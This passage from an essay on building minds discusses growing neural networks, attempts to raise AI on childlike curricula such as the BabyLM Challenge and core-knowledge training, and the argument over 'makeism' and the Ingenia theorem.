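None of these researchers took their rules of growth from biology in any detail. They searched for them, and for the digits and the running animal they did so by fitting labelled examples or recorded behaviour. Although these systems grow, their designers still find the growth rules by learning from data. The search would also be impractical for anything like a person. Testing 512 candidates in each of 300 generations means growing about 150,000 networks. If each one took a supercomputer twenty years, as in the lowest estimate above, the search would take three million years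 of computing.

### Raising a machine like a child

Other researchers copy what children learn and in what order, but not how tissue grows. Stefik and Price describe machines that begin with a few built-in abilities and learn more by acting in the world. By their account, such machines had not surpassed children younger than toddlers by 2024. Researchers had made progress with seeing, recognising and handling objects, but gestures, speech, reading and writing were still missing. Most of these missing abilities require a child to match the people around her, so even a machine that develops like a child faces the part of childhood that most resembles AI-by-Learning.

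In 2025, Luo and colleagues proposed growing AI like a child. They report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, came close to people at judging intentions, which children usually master at six or seven. But it failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which some children can do at three, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The researchers think language models lack core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, numbers, space and other people that infants have before they can talk. They see nothing in the design of these models that prevents the models from acquiring it, and propose to teach it with large amounts of artificial training data.

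Such a model would not grow in Hiesinger's sense, since engineers would train an ordinary network on a different curriculum. Some evidence suggests that a childlike curriculum does little by itself. In the BabyLM Challenge, reported by Alex Warstadt and colleagues in 2023, teams trained language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by her early teens. Many teams arranged the material from easy to hard, and most gained little or nothing. But they were ordering text, whereas Luo and colleagues want to add knowledge that text may not supply. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, the 2026 paper discussed earlier, draws on a different part of childhood, the search for mechanisms behind what one sees. Nobody has yet used any of these methods to raise a machine from infancy to anything like an adult mind.

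### Makeism

Van Rooij and colleagues would object to much of this work even if it succeeded, because they reject makeism. Guest and colleagues define a makeist as someone who takes computationalism to imply one or more of these claims:

- (a) People can make or remake cognition in computers.
- (b) Making cognition is enough to explain or understand it.
- (c) Explaining or understanding cognition requires making it.

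The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski came close to (c) in 2013 when he wrote that the only way to be sure we understand a mechanism is to replicate it in a different medium.

The 2024 paper declares (a) false and cites the Ingenia theorem as the reason. The theorem can't support this part of the case against makeism, because it doesn't establish that human behaviour is hard to learn and doesn't apply to a program that engineers copy from a growing brain. The paper's safer point, which doesn't need the theorem, is that (a) doesn't follow from computationalism, because a program can exist without anyone being able to find it.

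The case against (b) doesn't depend on the theorem. Guest and colleagues base it on multiple realisability, the principle behind the earlier comparison of analogue and digital clocks. Some of the Soviet machines ran IBM's software on quite different circuits, so someone who studied only those circuits could have been badly wrong about IBM's.

An even simpler argument against (b) is that parents have always made minds without learning how minds work. Turing likewise expected that the teacher of his child machine would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

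We can also reject (c) without the theorem. Astronomers explained the tides without making an ocean, and psychologists may be able to explain memory or reasoning without building a mind.

A simulated child could still be useful to researchers trying to explain the mind. Van Rooij and colleagues accept simulations as a way to test what a theory implies, and scientists could stop a simulated child, copy it, change one rule of growth and run it again, which they can't do with a real child. But if cognition is computation, the simulated child would have a mind like a real child's, and experimenting on her might raise much the same ethical objections.
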